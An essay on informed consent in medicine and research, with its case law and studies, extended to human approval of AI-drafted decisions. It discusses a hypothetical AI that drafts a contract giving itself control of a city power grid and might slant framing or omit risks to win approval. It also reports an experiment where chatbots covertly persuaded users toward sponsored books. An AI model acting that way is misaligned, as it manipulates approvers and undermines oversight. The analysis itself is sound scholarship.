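# Informed consent as a standard for human approval of AI-shaped decisions

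## What informed consent is, and the question AI raises

Informed consent is a person's permission for something that another party proposes to do to them, such as an operation or a drug trial. It requires that the person has been told what matters, understands it, is able to decide, and decides freely. Doctors need it before most substantial treatment, and researchers before most experiments on people. An American doctor who goes ahead without it may be sued for negligence, or for battery, the legal wrong of touching someone without permission. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, the requirement came to dominate clinical practice only during the twentieth century, replacing an ethos that left decisions to the physician. Philosophers still dispute its purpose (candidates include patients' welfare, their autonomy and the prevention of abuse), but they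 disagree much less about its components.

### The structure of consent

In outline, a person who gives consent permits someone else to do a particular thing to them, under a certain description. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a man who lets a physician touch his testicles to examine him for cancer. He has permitted the touching only as a cancer check, so a physician who touched him for some other reason would not have his permission.

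Consent makes it acceptable to do something to a person that would otherwise wrong them. *Transformative experience and informed consent to psychedelic-assisted psychotherapy* describes consent as lifting, for one specified action, the rights that by default protect everyone's body, property and life. *Advance research directives* points out that once one person has consented to another's action, a third person has neither a duty nor a right to stop it.

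In *Informed Consent and Genetic Information* (2001), the philosopher Onora O'Neill argues that people consent to specific propositions, which describe limited aspects of a situation, and that their consent does not extend even to closely related propositions. Someone who agrees to "a blood test" has not agreed to "a test for an inherited disease", even if the laboratory can run both on the same blood sample.

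A person must also show consent through behaviour, such as signing a form or, by convention, holding still while a nurse approaches with a syringe. But people can sign without understanding, or under threat, so valid consent has four requirements, which writers on the subject call validity conditions. Disclosure means that someone gives the person the material information, which is the information that would matter to the decision of a reasonable person in their position, or of this person in particular. Comprehension means that the person understands that information. Capacity means that the person is able to make this particular decision at this time. Voluntariness means that the decision is free from controlling influences.

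### From Schloendorff to the Belmont Report

Courts first protected only the right to refuse treatment. In January 1908 Mary Schloendorff entered the New York Hospital with a stomach complaint, and physicians found a lump. By her account, they told her they could not tell what it was without examining her under ether. She agreed to the examination but told the house physician that there must be no operation. She repeated this to a night nurse and to the doctor who gave her the gas, and both reassured her. While she was unconscious, a surgeon removed a tumour. She then developed gangrene in her left arm and lost some of her fingers.

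In *Schloendorff v. Society of the New York Hospital* (1914), Schloendorff said a surgeon had operated on her without her consent. The hospital's staff contradicted her, but the Court of Appeals of New York had to take her account as true because the trial judge had directed a verdict against her without letting the jury weigh it. Judge Benjamin Cardozo's opinion contains the sentence that later writers on consent quote most: every adult of sound mind "has a right to determine what shall be done with his own body". Cardozo added that a surgeon who operates without consent commits an assault. Schloendorff still lost, because she had sued the hospital, and the court held that the physicians were not its servants and had to answer for their own wrongs.

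Her complaint was that she had not consented to surgery. *The Nuremberg Code* of 1947 addressed the separate question of how much a person must know for consent to research to be valid. It set standards for judging the physicians who had experimented on prisoners in Nazi concentration camps. Its first principle makes voluntary consent essential and requires that the subject have legal capacity, free power of choice, and enough knowledge and comprehension to make "an understanding and enlightened decision". Before accepting consent, the experimenter must disclose the experiment's purpose, methods, duration and hazards, and its possible effects on the subject's health. These requirements cover all four validity conditions. The Code also makes everyone who initiates, directs or engages in the experiment personally responsible for the quality of the consent, and forbids them to delegate that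 duty.

The phrase "informed consent" entered American malpractice law ten years later. Martin Salgo, who was 55 and had cramping pains in his legs, went to a Stanford surgeon, Frank Gerbode, who suspected a blocked aorta. To find the blockage, the hospital's team put a needle through Salgo's back into the aorta, injected a contrast fluid and took X-rays. He woke the next morning with his legs permanently paralysed. Salgo, his wife and his son testified that nobody had told him he would have such a procedure. The doctors denied this but admitted they had not explained its details or possible dangers.

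In *Salgo v. Leland Stanford etc. Bd. Trustees* (1957), Justice Bray wrote that a physician who withholds facts necessary for an intelligent consent is liable to the patient, and that a physician may not play down known dangers to get consent. He also worried that listing every remote risk would frighten some patients out of operations they needed. He therefore allowed doctors some discretion in discussing risk, so long as they disclosed the facts "necessary to an informed consent". Bray did not say how to tell which facts those were, and later courts tried to do so in *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972) and *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). The appeal court reversed the judgment for Salgo because of faulty jury instructions on negligence, and left the case for a new trial. Even so, the LSU Law Center's *Informed Consent* notes that the traditional account dates informed consent litigation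 from this decision.

In 1979 a US national commission created by Congress published the *Belmont Report*, which set out principles for research on human subjects. The commission based informed consent on the principle of respect for persons and divided it into information, comprehension and voluntariness. It covered the capacity to consent under comprehension rather than separately, discussing young children, patients with mental disabilities and comatose patients.

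### Two senses of informed consent

By the 1980s, the conditions for informed consent were more or less settled. The bioethicists Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp (1986) argued in *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence* that people were using the term for two different things.

In the first sense, informed consent is an autonomous authorisation. A person gives it by intentionally authorising a professional to do something, with substantial understanding and while substantially free from control by others. The definition deliberately leaves out disclosure, because a physician who needs an operation may already know all about it and can give well-informed consent without being told anything by the surgeon.

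The important term is "authorise", which Faden and Beauchamp contrast with assent. A child who submits to a spanking from the school principal has gone along with it but has not given permission for it, and they think patients often submit to doctors in the same way. To authorise something is to use whatever right or power one has in the situation to give another person the right to act, and to take on some responsibility for what follows. The person must also understand that they are doing this. Someone who thinks the decision has already been made, and that their signature merely acknowledges it, has not authorised it.

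In the second sense, informed consent is any consent that satisfies an institution's rules. Faden and Beauchamp call this effective consent. The rules may require a list of disclosures, a witness or a one-day wait between the request and the procedure. They mostly govern the behaviour of the person who asks for consent, because a hospital or a court can check whether a doctor read out a list of risks far more easily than what went on in the patient's mind.

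Many doctors seem to have understood informed consent in something like the second sense. *Informed Consent* (Beauchamp and Faden, 1995) cites a 1982 survey that asked American physicians what the term meant to them. Only 26 percent mentioned patients giving permission or agreeing to treatment. As Beauchamp and Faden interpret the survey, most of the others thought informed consent meant explaining things to patients.

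Consent can satisfy either sense without satisfying the other. Faden and Beauchamp imagine a nineteen-year-old who, after long thought and detailed discussion with the transplant team, gives a kidney to her injured twin in a state where the age of consent to surgery is twenty-one. She has authorised the operation autonomously, but her consent is not legally valid. Their example of the reverse is a North Carolina statute under which a signed form was valid consent if a reasonable person would have understood the information, even if the actual patient had not.

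*Madrigal v. Quilligan*, a lawsuit over sterilisations at a public hospital in Los Angeles, shows what the reverse can mean for a patient. Dolores Madrigal went there in October 1973 to give birth to her second child. By her account, she had already dismissed a doctor's and a nurse's suggestions that she agree to sterilisation. During labour, staff put consent forms in front of her and told her to sign. The forms were in English and her main language was Spanish. Staff assured her that the operation was easy to reverse. She signed, in severe pain, and they sterilised her. Another of the women, Consuelo Hermosillo, signed after staff falsely told her that she needed the operation to avoid death, as Karina Cardenas recounts in *Who Makes the Decision to Sterilize Mexican Women?*

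If these accounts are right, neither woman authorised anything in the first sense. Madrigal could not read what she was signing and had been misinformed about whether the operation was permanent, and Hermosillo chose in response to a threat that did not exist. The hospital still had their signatures, and it operated. Maya Manian's *The Story of Madrigal v. Quilligan* (2018) recounts how ten women sued and a federal court refused them a remedy. Refusing damages did not mean the court had found every form in order, but in practice the signatures were enough. California later strengthened its rules on consent to sterilisation, and Manian credits the ten women with prompting the change.

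People can sign a consent form without understanding it, even when there is no such abuse. In *How informed is signed consent?* (Byrne, Napier and Cuschieri, 1988), an independent observer interviewed 100 patients at a British teaching hospital two to five days after surgery. Twenty-seven did not know which organ the surgeon had operated on, and 44 did not know exactly what the procedure had been. Some of them may have known when they signed and forgotten since, so the figures do not show how many consents were defective at the time.

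Faden and Beauchamp hold that institutional rules should be judged against the first sense. Other things being equal, they consider one set of rules better than another if it produces more autonomous authorisations, rejects fewer of them on formal grounds, and accepts fewer approvals that are not autonomous. They do not set a percentage of autonomous authorisations that good rules must reach. They grant that institutions also have to consider cost, efficiency, patients' welfare and what can be proved in court. Rules may therefore depart from the ideal, but whoever defends the departure has to justify it. Some philosophers think this benchmark is too demanding, and would accept consent as valid if the person had a fair opportunity to understand, whether or not they used it.

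### The question for AI

AI systems now draft plans, select options and recommend courses of action for people to approve. Here, a decision is AI-shaped if an AI supplied the options, the information, the recommendation or the draft. The approver is the person or body whose approval the decision needs. Faden and Beauchamp's distinction applies fairly directly to these approvals. An approval is genuine if it meets the conditions under which it authorises the decision, and nominal if it has only the form of approval. The question is when an approver's yes to an AI-shaped decision authorises it.

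The literature on consent already discusses a different question about AI. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the possibility that patients will one day refuse treatments that algorithms or large language models reliably predict they would be glad to have had. In that case, the prediction conflicts with the patient's own answer. When a person approves an AI-shaped decision, the doubt is about how they reached their answer.

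On Faden and Beauchamp's account, the source of a proposal does not matter as long as the person authorises it autonomously, so AI authorship alone does not rule out informed consent. They even allow that a patient could, in an unusual case, autonomously authorise a physician to make all the decisions about treatment. By the same reasoning, a person could autonomously hand a whole class of decisions to an AI. But a system that writes the proposal may also choose which risks the approver hears about, which alternatives appear beside it, and how the proposal is described. Doctors have much the same power over patients, which is a reason to look to medicine for a standard but does not show that the standard fits AI. Faden and Beauchamp confined the term "informed consent" to treatment and research, so extending it to AI needs a separate argument.

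Suppose a city's energy board has to vote on a ten-year contract for running the local power grid. An AI drafted the contract, which would put that same AI in charge of the grid. The contract takes effect only if the board approves it.

A quorum, a recorded vote and a signature would satisfy the board's rules, and in the institutional sense the city would have consented. Whether the members had authorised the arrangement would depend partly on what they thought the contract did, and whether they realised they were handing over control of the grid and not just buying software to help the engineers. The minutes may well leave this out. No procedure would change the fact that the board would be deciding for everyone in the city who uses electricity, whereas Mary Schloendorff, in the hospital, was deciding about her own body.

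## Disclosure: what a person must be told

Courts have used three standards to decide how much a doctor has to tell a patient. Under the professional practice standard, the doctor must say what responsible colleagues would say. The reasonable patient standard requires the doctor to disclose whatever a reasonable person in the patient's position would find significant. The individual patient standard adds whatever this particular patient would find significant, given her own worries and circumstances.

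### From the doctor's custom to the patient's need

Jerry Canterbury was nineteen when he developed severe pain between his shoulder blades. His neurosurgeon, William Spence, suspected a ruptured disc, and in February 1959 he told Canterbury he would need a laminectomy, in which the surgeon removes part of a vertebra. Canterbury did not object or ask for details. His mother asked Spence by telephone whether the operation was serious, and he said it was no more serious than any other operation.

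The day after the operation, Canterbury fell from his hospital bed, and within hours he could not move his legs. At the trial nine years later, he still needed crutches and was incontinent. Spence testified that about one percent of laminectomies end in paralysis even without an accident. He thought it bad practice to tell patients this, because it might discourage them from having surgery they needed, or upset them enough to make the result worse.

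In 1972, most American courts decided whether a doctor should have disclosed a risk by asking whether other doctors in the area disclosed it. Judge Spottswood Robinson of the D.C. Circuit rejected that test in *Canterbury v. Spence*. He doubted that doctors had any real custom about disclosure, and suspected that medical witnesses who testified to one would only be giving their own opinions. He also thought that letting doctors set the standard would give them a decision that belonged to the patient. Doctors learn from their training how often a laminectomy causes paralysis, but whether to tell a patient about that risk is often not a medical question. Under Robinson's test, a doctor must disclose a risk if it is material, meaning that a reasonable person in the patient's position, as the doctor knows or should know it, would probably consider the risk significant.

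Robinson wrote that the best rule for patients would make doctors disclose whatever the particular patient would think significant. He did not go that far, because doctors could hardly know what that was and he did not want to hold them liable for failing to guess. The court sent the case back for a new trial, and the second jury found for Spence.

Britain kept the professional standard for much longer. Nadine Montgomery, who had diabetes and was just over five feet tall, was expecting her first child in 1999. Diabetic women tend to have large babies, whose shoulders can be too wide to pass through the pelvis after the head has come out. Doctors call this shoulder dystocia, and for diabetic mothers the risk was 9 to 10 percent. Montgomery told her obstetrician, Dina McLellan, more than once that she was worried about the baby's size. McLellan did not mention shoulder dystocia. She thought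 the risk of serious harm to the baby was very small, and she believed that if she raised the subject, most women would ask for a caesarean, which she did not think was in their interests.

The baby's shoulders stuck, and he was short of oxygen for the 12 minutes it took McLellan to free him. He has cerebral palsy and a paralysed arm. The Scottish courts ruled against Montgomery because responsible doctors supported McLellan's silence. The UK Supreme Court reversed them in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). It adopted the reasonable patient standard and added the individual one, under which a risk is also material if the doctor knows, or ought to know, that this patient would probably attach significance to it. The addition came from an Australian case in which a woman already blind in one eye had anxiously questioned her surgeon about an operation that carried a risk of blindness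 in the other. Robinson's worry about guesswork is much weaker under this rule, since the doctor is responsible only for what she could reasonably have known about the patient.

### Materiality, harm and silence for the patient's good

Both courts refused to set a percentage at which a risk becomes material. A small chance of death or serious disability can matter a great deal. The UK Supreme Court listed other considerations, such as the effect on the patient's life, what she hopes to gain from the treatment, and the risks of the alternatives. Doctors need not mention dangers that everyone knows about, such as infection after surgery, or ones the patient has already discovered.

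The size of the risk a doctor describes also depends on which event the doctor counts. The Scottish judges looked at the risk of grave injury to the baby. When shoulder dystocia occurred in a diabetic mother, the chance of injury to the nerves of the baby's arm was about 0.2 percent, and the chance of cerebral palsy or death from a trapped cord was below 0.1 percent. The Supreme Court looked at shoulder dystocia itself, which is an emergency for the mother whatever happens to the child. Staff may have to cut through the joint at the front of her pelvis, or push the baby's head back inside her to operate. A doctor could therefore have truthfully described the risk of Montgomery's delivery as less than one in a thousand or as one in ten.

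A patient who sues over a missing warning must also prove causation. She must show that the undisclosed risk occurred and harmed her, and that disclosure would likely have changed the decision. In *Canterbury* the D.C. Circuit asked what a prudent person in the patient's position would have decided, because it distrusted the hindsight of patients who had already been injured. The British judges asked what Montgomery herself would have done, and relied on McLellan's testimony that she would no doubt have requested a caesarean.

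Causation matters more for compensation than for whether the person authorised the decision. A patient who was never told of a serious risk but came through unharmed has nothing to sue over, yet her permission was as uninformed as if she had been harmed. Materiality is also the easier test to meet, because a fact can deserve weight in a decision without being enough to change it. Anyone judging an approval before its results are known can apply only the materiality test.

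Doctors need not disclose risks before treating an unconscious patient in an emergency, or when a patient says that she would rather not hear them. Therapeutic privilege also lets a doctor withhold information that would itself seriously harm the patient, for instance by making her too distraught to decide rationally. Robinson warned that this exception could undo the duty to disclose if doctors used it whenever they feared a refusal. Spence and McLellan had both withheld risks partly because they expected disclosure to lead patients to the wrong choice, and neither court accepted that reason. McLellan was free to explain why she preferred a vaginal birth, once Montgomery knew the arguments on each side.

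### Who writes the list of options

*Montgomery* also requires doctors to tell patients about reasonable alternative treatments. In *McCulloch and others v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023), the UK Supreme Court left it to the medical profession to decide which alternatives are reasonable. Mr McCulloch, aged 39, went into hospital with chest pains in March 2012. His cardiologist, Dr Labinjoh, considered anti-inflammatory drugs such as ibuprofen inappropriate because he had no clear diagnosis of pericarditis, an inflammation of the sac around the heart, and told her he was no longer in pain. She did not mention the drugs to him. He went home on 6 April and died of a cardiac arrest the next day. His family argued that he would have taken the drugs, and lived, if she had mentioned them. Some doctors would have prescribed them, but the family lost because a responsible body of medical opinion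 supported Labinjoh's judgment.

The judges explained the rule with an example. Suppose there are ten possible treatments for a condition, and the doctor considers four of them reasonable, a view that responsible professional opinion supports. She must tell the patient about all four, including any she does not recommend, and explain their advantages, disadvantages and material risks, but she need not mention the other six. If doing nothing is also reasonable, she must tell the patient that too.

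The family's lawyer objected that this undermined the right to choose that *Montgomery* had recognised. The UK Supreme Court replied that judging which treatments suit a patient is a matter of medical skill. It thought the family's view would require doctors to describe treatments they considered unsuitable, or even dangerous, for the patient, and would overwhelm patients with information. These are good reasons not to make every doctor describe every treatment. But a patient who never hears of a treatment cannot ask for it or ask another doctor about it. Lawyers had made the point about second opinions in an earlier Scottish case.

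So disclosing risks does not limit the power of whoever writes the list of options. The patient in the example could know everything about the four treatments and not know that there were six more. In medicine, other doctors can say whether it was reasonable to drop the six, and a court can hear their evidence. If an AI cut ten plans to four, a reviewer could judge whether the cut was reasonable only by finding out what the other six had been.

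Professional knowledge also limits which risks a doctor can disclose. The judges in *McCulloch* discussed the case of Mrs Duce, whose hysterectomy left her in permanent pain. Her surgeons had not warned her of chronic pain, but she lost her claim, partly because gynaecologists in 2008 did not yet understand that risk well enough to have a duty to mention it. Advisers can disclose only what they know or ought to know, so they need to tell the person deciding when little is known about a risk.

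### The adviser's own interests

John Moore went to the UCLA Medical Center in 1976 with hairy-cell leukaemia. His physician, David Golde, recommended removing his spleen, and Moore signed the consent form. According to Moore's complaint, Golde had by then arranged to take parts of the spleen for research unrelated to his care. Over the next seven years, Moore travelled from Seattle several times so that Golde could take blood, skin, bone marrow and sperm. Golde said this was necessary for Moore's health. Golde developed a patented cell line from Moore's cells and acquired rights to 75,000 shares in a biotechnology company, which also agreed to pay him and the university at least $330,000.

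In *Moore v. Regents of University of California* (1990), the Supreme Court of California took these allegations as true because the case had not yet gone to trial. It held that a doctor seeking consent must disclose any personal interest, research or financial, that may affect his medical judgment. Golde argued that what happened to the cells after removal could not affect Moore's medical interests. The court answered that a doctor who already wants the cells may take that into account when he recommends the operation, perhaps without noticing. Moore might well have needed the operation anyway, but that did not excuse Golde's failure to disclose his interest. The judges admitted that hearing about a doctor's finances could distract a patient from his own health, but they left the patient to deal with that.

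Experiments suggest that patients may handle disclosed conflicts of interest badly. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) tested disclosure with jars of coins. The volunteers were 146 students at Carnegie Mellon University, according to Relias Media's *COI disclosure not a surefire remedy*. Estimators guessed what each jar was worth and earned more for accuracy. Advisers, who had a better look at the jars, suggested a value. When advisers had a conflict of interest, they earned more if the estimators guessed too high. Only some estimators learned about this arrangement.

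Disclosure left the estimators worse off, because advisers exaggerated more once the estimators knew about the conflict, and the estimators did not discount the advice enough to make up for it. The same researchers found similar results with Pittsburgh house prices in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011). They suggest that advisers may inflate their figures because they expect people to discount them, and that advisers may also feel freer to mislead someone who has been warned. Consistent with the second explanation, participants in a follow-up study judged biased advice to be less unethical when a disclosure came before it.

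Disclosure can also put pressure on the person who receives it. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah (2011), in *The Limits of Transparency*, describe an experiment in which people chose between two dice lotteries, one worth more than twice as much as the other on average. Some advisers would gain only if the chooser took the worse lottery. When these advisers recommended the worse lottery, 52 percent of choosers followed the advice if they did not know about the conflict, and 81 percent did if the adviser disclosed it. Choosers who heard the disclosure trusted the advice less but followed it more often, apparently because refusing would have looked like an accusation or an unwillingness to help the adviser.

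Other experiments have found that disclosure reduces bias. Cain and Banker (2020) argue in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* that people taking advice in those experiments could often tell that an adviser had lied, or could punish bad advice automatically, whereas most bias in medicine is unintentional and hard to prove. This is a plausible explanation for the differing results, though Cain is defending experiments that he helped to run. Deck and Tracy, who also used coin jars in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, found that mandatory disclosure can make a conflict of interest worse, but say that such disclosure may be unnecessary where advisers have to compete for clients.

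Choosers in the dice experiments followed bad advice less often when they had time to think, when they decided in private, or when someone other than the adviser told them about the conflict. In a separate study, a second opinion from an unconflicted adviser also helped, but only if people received both opinions at once, knew which adviser had the conflict, and could see that the conflicted advice was biased. All these advisers were human. Embarrassment about seeming to accuse an adviser may matter less when the adviser is software, but it could return if the colleague who bought the software is present.

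### Lies and half-truths

A doctor can mislead a patient without saying anything false. At his second trial, Spence acknowledged that he had warned the Canterburys of possible "weakness" but not of paralysis. McLellan told Montgomery that the staff would turn to a caesarean if labour ran into difficulty. That is true of many difficulties, but in shoulder dystocia the baby's head is already out, and a caesarean is possible only if someone first pushes it back. The materiality test can deal with half-truths like these without anyone having to find a false statement, because it starts from what the patient needed to know.

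If Moore's allegations were right, Golde lied to him. Moore said that when he asked whether his cells had any commercial value, Golde said no, even when Golde was already seeking a patent.

Most philosophers hold that a serious lie invalidates the consent it produces, but laypeople tend to disagree. In *Commonsense Consent* (2020), the legal scholar Roseanna Sommers gave people more than two dozen scenarios in which someone is lied to and therefore agrees to something, such as surgery, medical research or a police search. Most respondents said that the deceived person had consented. They may have meant only that the person said yes, in which case they could still blame the liar. Either way, a misled approver may sincerely report having approved, and onlookers may agree, so asking people afterwards whether they consented is a poor way to find out whether deception invalidated the approval.

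### Whether patients must be told about AI

In *Informed Consent and Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2020), the legal scholar Glenn Cohen imagined a surgeon who recommends removing a patient's prostate and explains the risks, but does not say that an AI helped her reach the recommendation. On his reading of American case law, a doctor would generally not be liable for leaving that out. He discussed possible exceptions, such as when the patient asks directly, the AI plays an outsized role in the decision, or the hospital uses the AI to save money. The last resembles *Moore*, since the patient would have reason to wonder whose interests the recommendation served.

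Legislators have since created disclosure duties by statute. California's AB 3030, in force since January 2025, requires health facilities to tell patients when generative AI has written them a message about clinical matters, unless a licensed professional has read and reviewed it. Texas's HB 149, in force since January 2026, requires providers to tell patients when they use AI in their care, and allows extra time in emergencies. The California exemption assumes that a professional who has reviewed a message has adopted it as their own, which depends on how carefully they read it.

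Brown and Yamoah (2026), in *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients*, examine systems whose output nobody has to review. In Tanzania, software reads chest X-rays for tuberculosis in places that have no radiologist. In an early validation study, it scored 0.84 at distinguishing patients with tuberculosis from those without, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. According to Brown and Yamoah, patients do not learn that software read their X-ray or how often it is wrong, and have no formal way to ask for a human reading. A false negative could send someone home with an untreated infectious disease. Brown and Yamoah describe similar gaps in eye and tuberculosis screening in Zambia and in symptom-checking chatbots in Ghana. They propose "agent-aware" consent, along with a right to human review and explanations suited to local conditions. They acknowledge that nobody has systematically studied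 what patients in the region know about these systems.

Under the materiality test, the case for disclosure is strong when no human reviews the AI's result, because many patients would want a human to review it if they knew that no one had. The case is weaker when a doctor uses an AI as she might use a textbook and reaches her own view. But telling patients only that an AI took part does not tell them what it emphasised or left out.

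### A "Sponsored" label on a persuasive chatbot

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested whether telling people about an AI's bias protects them from it. They recruited 2,012 American eBook readers, who each chose one book from a catalogue of 5,495. The researchers randomly chose a fifth of the books to be "sponsored". Some participants used an ordinary search page, and the others talked to a chatbot that ran on one of five leading models of the time, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

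The experiment had five conditions. After choosing, participants reported whether they had noticed any steering and, if so, towards which products. Detection accuracy is the share of the products they named that were sponsored, and is zero for anyone who reported no steering. Participants then decided whether to keep the book or take a dollar instead. They made that decision again after the researchers explained the experiment and identified the sponsored books.

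| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy | Change in share keeping the book after debriefing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 points (not significant) |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 points |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% | about −5 points |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 points |
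| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% | about −5 points |

Moving from a search page to a chatbot made little difference by itself. The share of people who chose a sponsored book more than doubled when the chatbot was told to persuade, and the five models did not differ significantly. Only 22.3 percent of the people who used the persuading chatbot noticed any steering. Those who noticed were usually right about which books the chatbot favoured.

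The warning and labels roughly doubled detection accuracy but lowered the share of people choosing sponsored books by only 5.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. This does not prove the labels had no effect, because Salvi and colleagues planned a sample large enough to detect a difference of about ten points, and they ran the labelled condition in February 2026, about two weeks after the unlabelled one. More than half of the people told about the promotion still chose a promoted book.

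The chatbots' methods may help to explain why. They almost always praised sponsored books, but the strongest predictors of a sponsored choice were caveats about the other books and flat descriptions of them. This is a correlation, because the models chose their own tactics in each conversation. Outright falsehoods were only about three percentage points more common in descriptions of sponsored books, so a rule against lying would have caught very little. The labels showed which books had a sponsor, but not that the lukewarm remarks about the rest were part of the same sales effort. Loewenstein and colleagues had made a similar point about human advisers, that people ignore a disclosed conflict when they don't know how it changes the advice.

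Between 30.3 and 38.7 percent of participants in each condition at first kept their book rather than take the dollar, with no significant differences between conditions. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that the persuasion produced real conviction. The evidence is fairly weak, since most people in every condition preferred the dollar. After debriefing, the share who kept their book fell by a net five percentage points, which is roughly one in seven of those who had kept it at first. Most of those who had kept their book stood by their choice, but being content with it afterwards does not show that they had understood how they came to pick it.

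Choosing a free eBook also matters far less than agreeing to an operation or a contract, so participants had little reason to be careful. They chose alone in a single session, and the researchers had asked them not to look the books up online. An energy board could take months, question the supplier and hire an engineer. It might resist persuasion much better, or it might rely on the AI more heavily because a grid contract is harder to judge than a novel. The experiment cannot show which would happen, but it is a reason not to treat a label as sufficient protection.

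### What an AI would have to tell the energy board

The board from the opening section is considering a ten-year contract that would put the AI that drafted it in charge of the city's power grid. Under *Montgomery*, the members would need to hear about its material risks, and about any risk they had shown they cared about. If one member had asked at several meetings how the city could get out of the contract early, the exit terms would be material for her even if her colleagues had no interest in them. A version of therapeutic privilege would be hard to justify, since reading a risk assessment would not make the members ill. The AI would be doing what McLellan did if it left something out because the members would vote no if they knew about it.

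The board would also need to know which options the AI had considered and dropped, with a short reason for each. These options might include a two-year trial, a contract with another supplier, or having the AI advise while engineers keep control. A doctor can leave six treatments off her list because other doctors can judge the omission. The board's own engineers could judge the AI's omissions in the same way, provided they saw the longer list.

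Disclosure should cover uncertainty. A forecast that the AI will cut power failures by a third means little to board members unless they know what it is based on. If the AI has never run a grid through an ice storm, or has done so only in simulation, the board should be told so along with the forecast.

The AI has an unusually direct stake in the contract, because approval would give it control of the grid. Its developer would presumably also be paid for ten years. *Moore* would require disclosure of both interests, whether or not an AI can want anything. It would be enough that the AI's training or instructions might have biased the draft towards approval. The dice experiments suggest that the board should hear about these interests from someone other than the AI, and should not vote at the same meeting.

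Lastly, the members would need to know how the AI had selected what they were reading. It might have called the arrangement "automated support" when "transfer of control" was equally accurate, or described the rival supplier in two flat sentences. It might have written five summaries and submitted the one it predicted the members were most likely to approve. The members would not learn about the other four by confirming that every statement in that summary was true.

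## Comprehension: how much a person must understand

A doctor can meet every disclosure standard even if the patient doesn't understand what was disclosed. Koch argues in *Reimagining Informed Consent* (2024) that American courts look almost entirely at what the doctor disclosed. Doctors respond by disclosing more than patients can follow, because they think a longer list will protect them in a lawsuit. Koch wants courts to consider also whether the particular patient understood the risks, benefits and alternatives.

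Understanding a fact is also different from seeing that it applies to oneself. A woman in a cancer trial may be able to explain that a computer assigns the drugs at random and still believe that her doctor chose hers to suit her case. *The reality of informed consent* (Pietrzykowski and Smilowska, 2021) reviewed 14 studies of what trial participants understood. In one of them, all 50 American cancer patients knew they had joined a research study, but only 20 percent understood that the benefits were uncertain and that taking part carried extra risks. Some people are too ill to connect such facts with their own situation and may lack capacity. But the review excluded studies of patients with cognitive decline, so incapacity is unlikely to explain much of the problem.

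### What trial participants understand

*Participants’ understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades* (Tam, Huy and colleagues, 2015) combined the results of 103 studies. Randomisation means assigning treatments to participants by chance. A placebo is a dummy treatment used for comparison.

| Component of consent | Participants who understood it |
|---|---|
| Freedom to withdraw at any time | 75.8% |
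| Taking part is voluntary | 74.7% |
| Potential benefits | 74.0% |
| Purpose of the study | 69.6% |
| Risks and side effects | 67.0% |
| The trial compares treatments | 62.9% |
| Able to name at least one risk | 54.9% |
| Placebo | 53.3% |
| Randomisation | 52.1% |

Results varied widely around these averages. In the studies that Pietrzykowski and Smilowska reviewed, understanding of randomisation ranged from 10 to 96 percent. Participants did worse on several items, including the purpose of the study and naming a risk, when researchers asked open-ended questions than when they offered answers to choose from. Some people can apparently recognise a right answer they could not have produced. The later researchers tested people, the fewer could name a risk, probably because some had forgotten.

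There is no agreed pass mark either. In *Understanding Informed Consent*, a Romanian study, people averaged 6.81 out of 8 on questions about a standard consent scenario, but the test has no validated cutoff for sufficient understanding.

Tam and colleagues found no improvement in participants' understanding over thirty years, despite researchers' many attempts to improve consent. They suggest that trials may have become harder to explain, that researchers may not have tried hard enough, or that participants may already understand as much as they ever will. Their analysis may also have lacked the statistical power to detect an improvement.

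### The therapeutic misconception

In ordinary care, a doctor chooses the treatment she thinks is best for the patient, whereas a trial aims to produce knowledge, and its protocol largely determines what happens to the patient. In 1982 Paul Appelbaum, Loren Roth and Charles Lidz coined the term "therapeutic misconception" for participants' tendency to confuse trials with ordinary care.

Tam and colleagues counted participants as having the misconception only if they did not realise that the treatment might not work. Even on this narrow definition, more than a third had it. Participants in phase I trials, which usually test a new drug's safety and dose on a small number of people, were more likely than others to understand the risks and to know that they could withdraw, but they were also more likely to have the misconception.

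A participant can also know that she is in an experiment but get the odds wrong. *Therapeutic misunderstandings in modern research* calls this "therapeutic misestimation", a term from the bioethicists Horng and Grady. They consider therapeutic misconception always ethically troubling, because the person is mistaken about what kind of activity she has joined. How much a misestimation matters depends on its size and on the person. A professional violinist who badly underestimates the chance of nerve damage in her fingertips makes a much more serious mistake than most people would with the same estimate.

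Better explanations can reduce therapeutic misconception. *Reducing therapeutic misconception* asked 154 people to consider hypothetical trials. Those who received an explanation of the scientific reasons for the way trials work scored 24.9 on a scale of therapeutic misconception, against 30.9 for the control group. About 52 percent of them were willing to join the trial, against 56 percent of the control group, but the difference was not significant. This offers some reassurance that a clear explanation would not drive volunteers away, though people facing a real disease and a real trial might react differently.

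### Teach-back, quizzes and shorter forms

In teach-back, the doctor asks the patient to explain in her own words what she has just heard, corrects any mistakes, and asks again. A written quiz works similarly if someone goes over the wrong answers before accepting a signature. Both methods produce evidence of what the person understands when deciding, which a signature does not.

It is harder to say how much teach-back and quizzes help. Tam and colleagues cite an analysis of many attempts to improve understanding, which found significant gains from better consent forms and longer discussions but not from multimedia presentations. Teach-back lengthens the discussion, so this is indirect evidence in its favour. One malaria vaccine study in the United States and Mali used a questionnaire originally designed as a teaching tool. Between 93 and 98 percent of participants, depending on the group,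 understood that they could withdraw, but only 48 to 85 percent understood safety and side effects. The questionnaire may have contributed to the high scores, but it did not make everyone understand the risks.

Either method can also test the wrong thing. A patient who repeats "one in a hundred people has a stroke" has shown that she was listening. The doctor can learn more about whether she has applied the figure to herself by asking what she would do about her job if she had a stroke.

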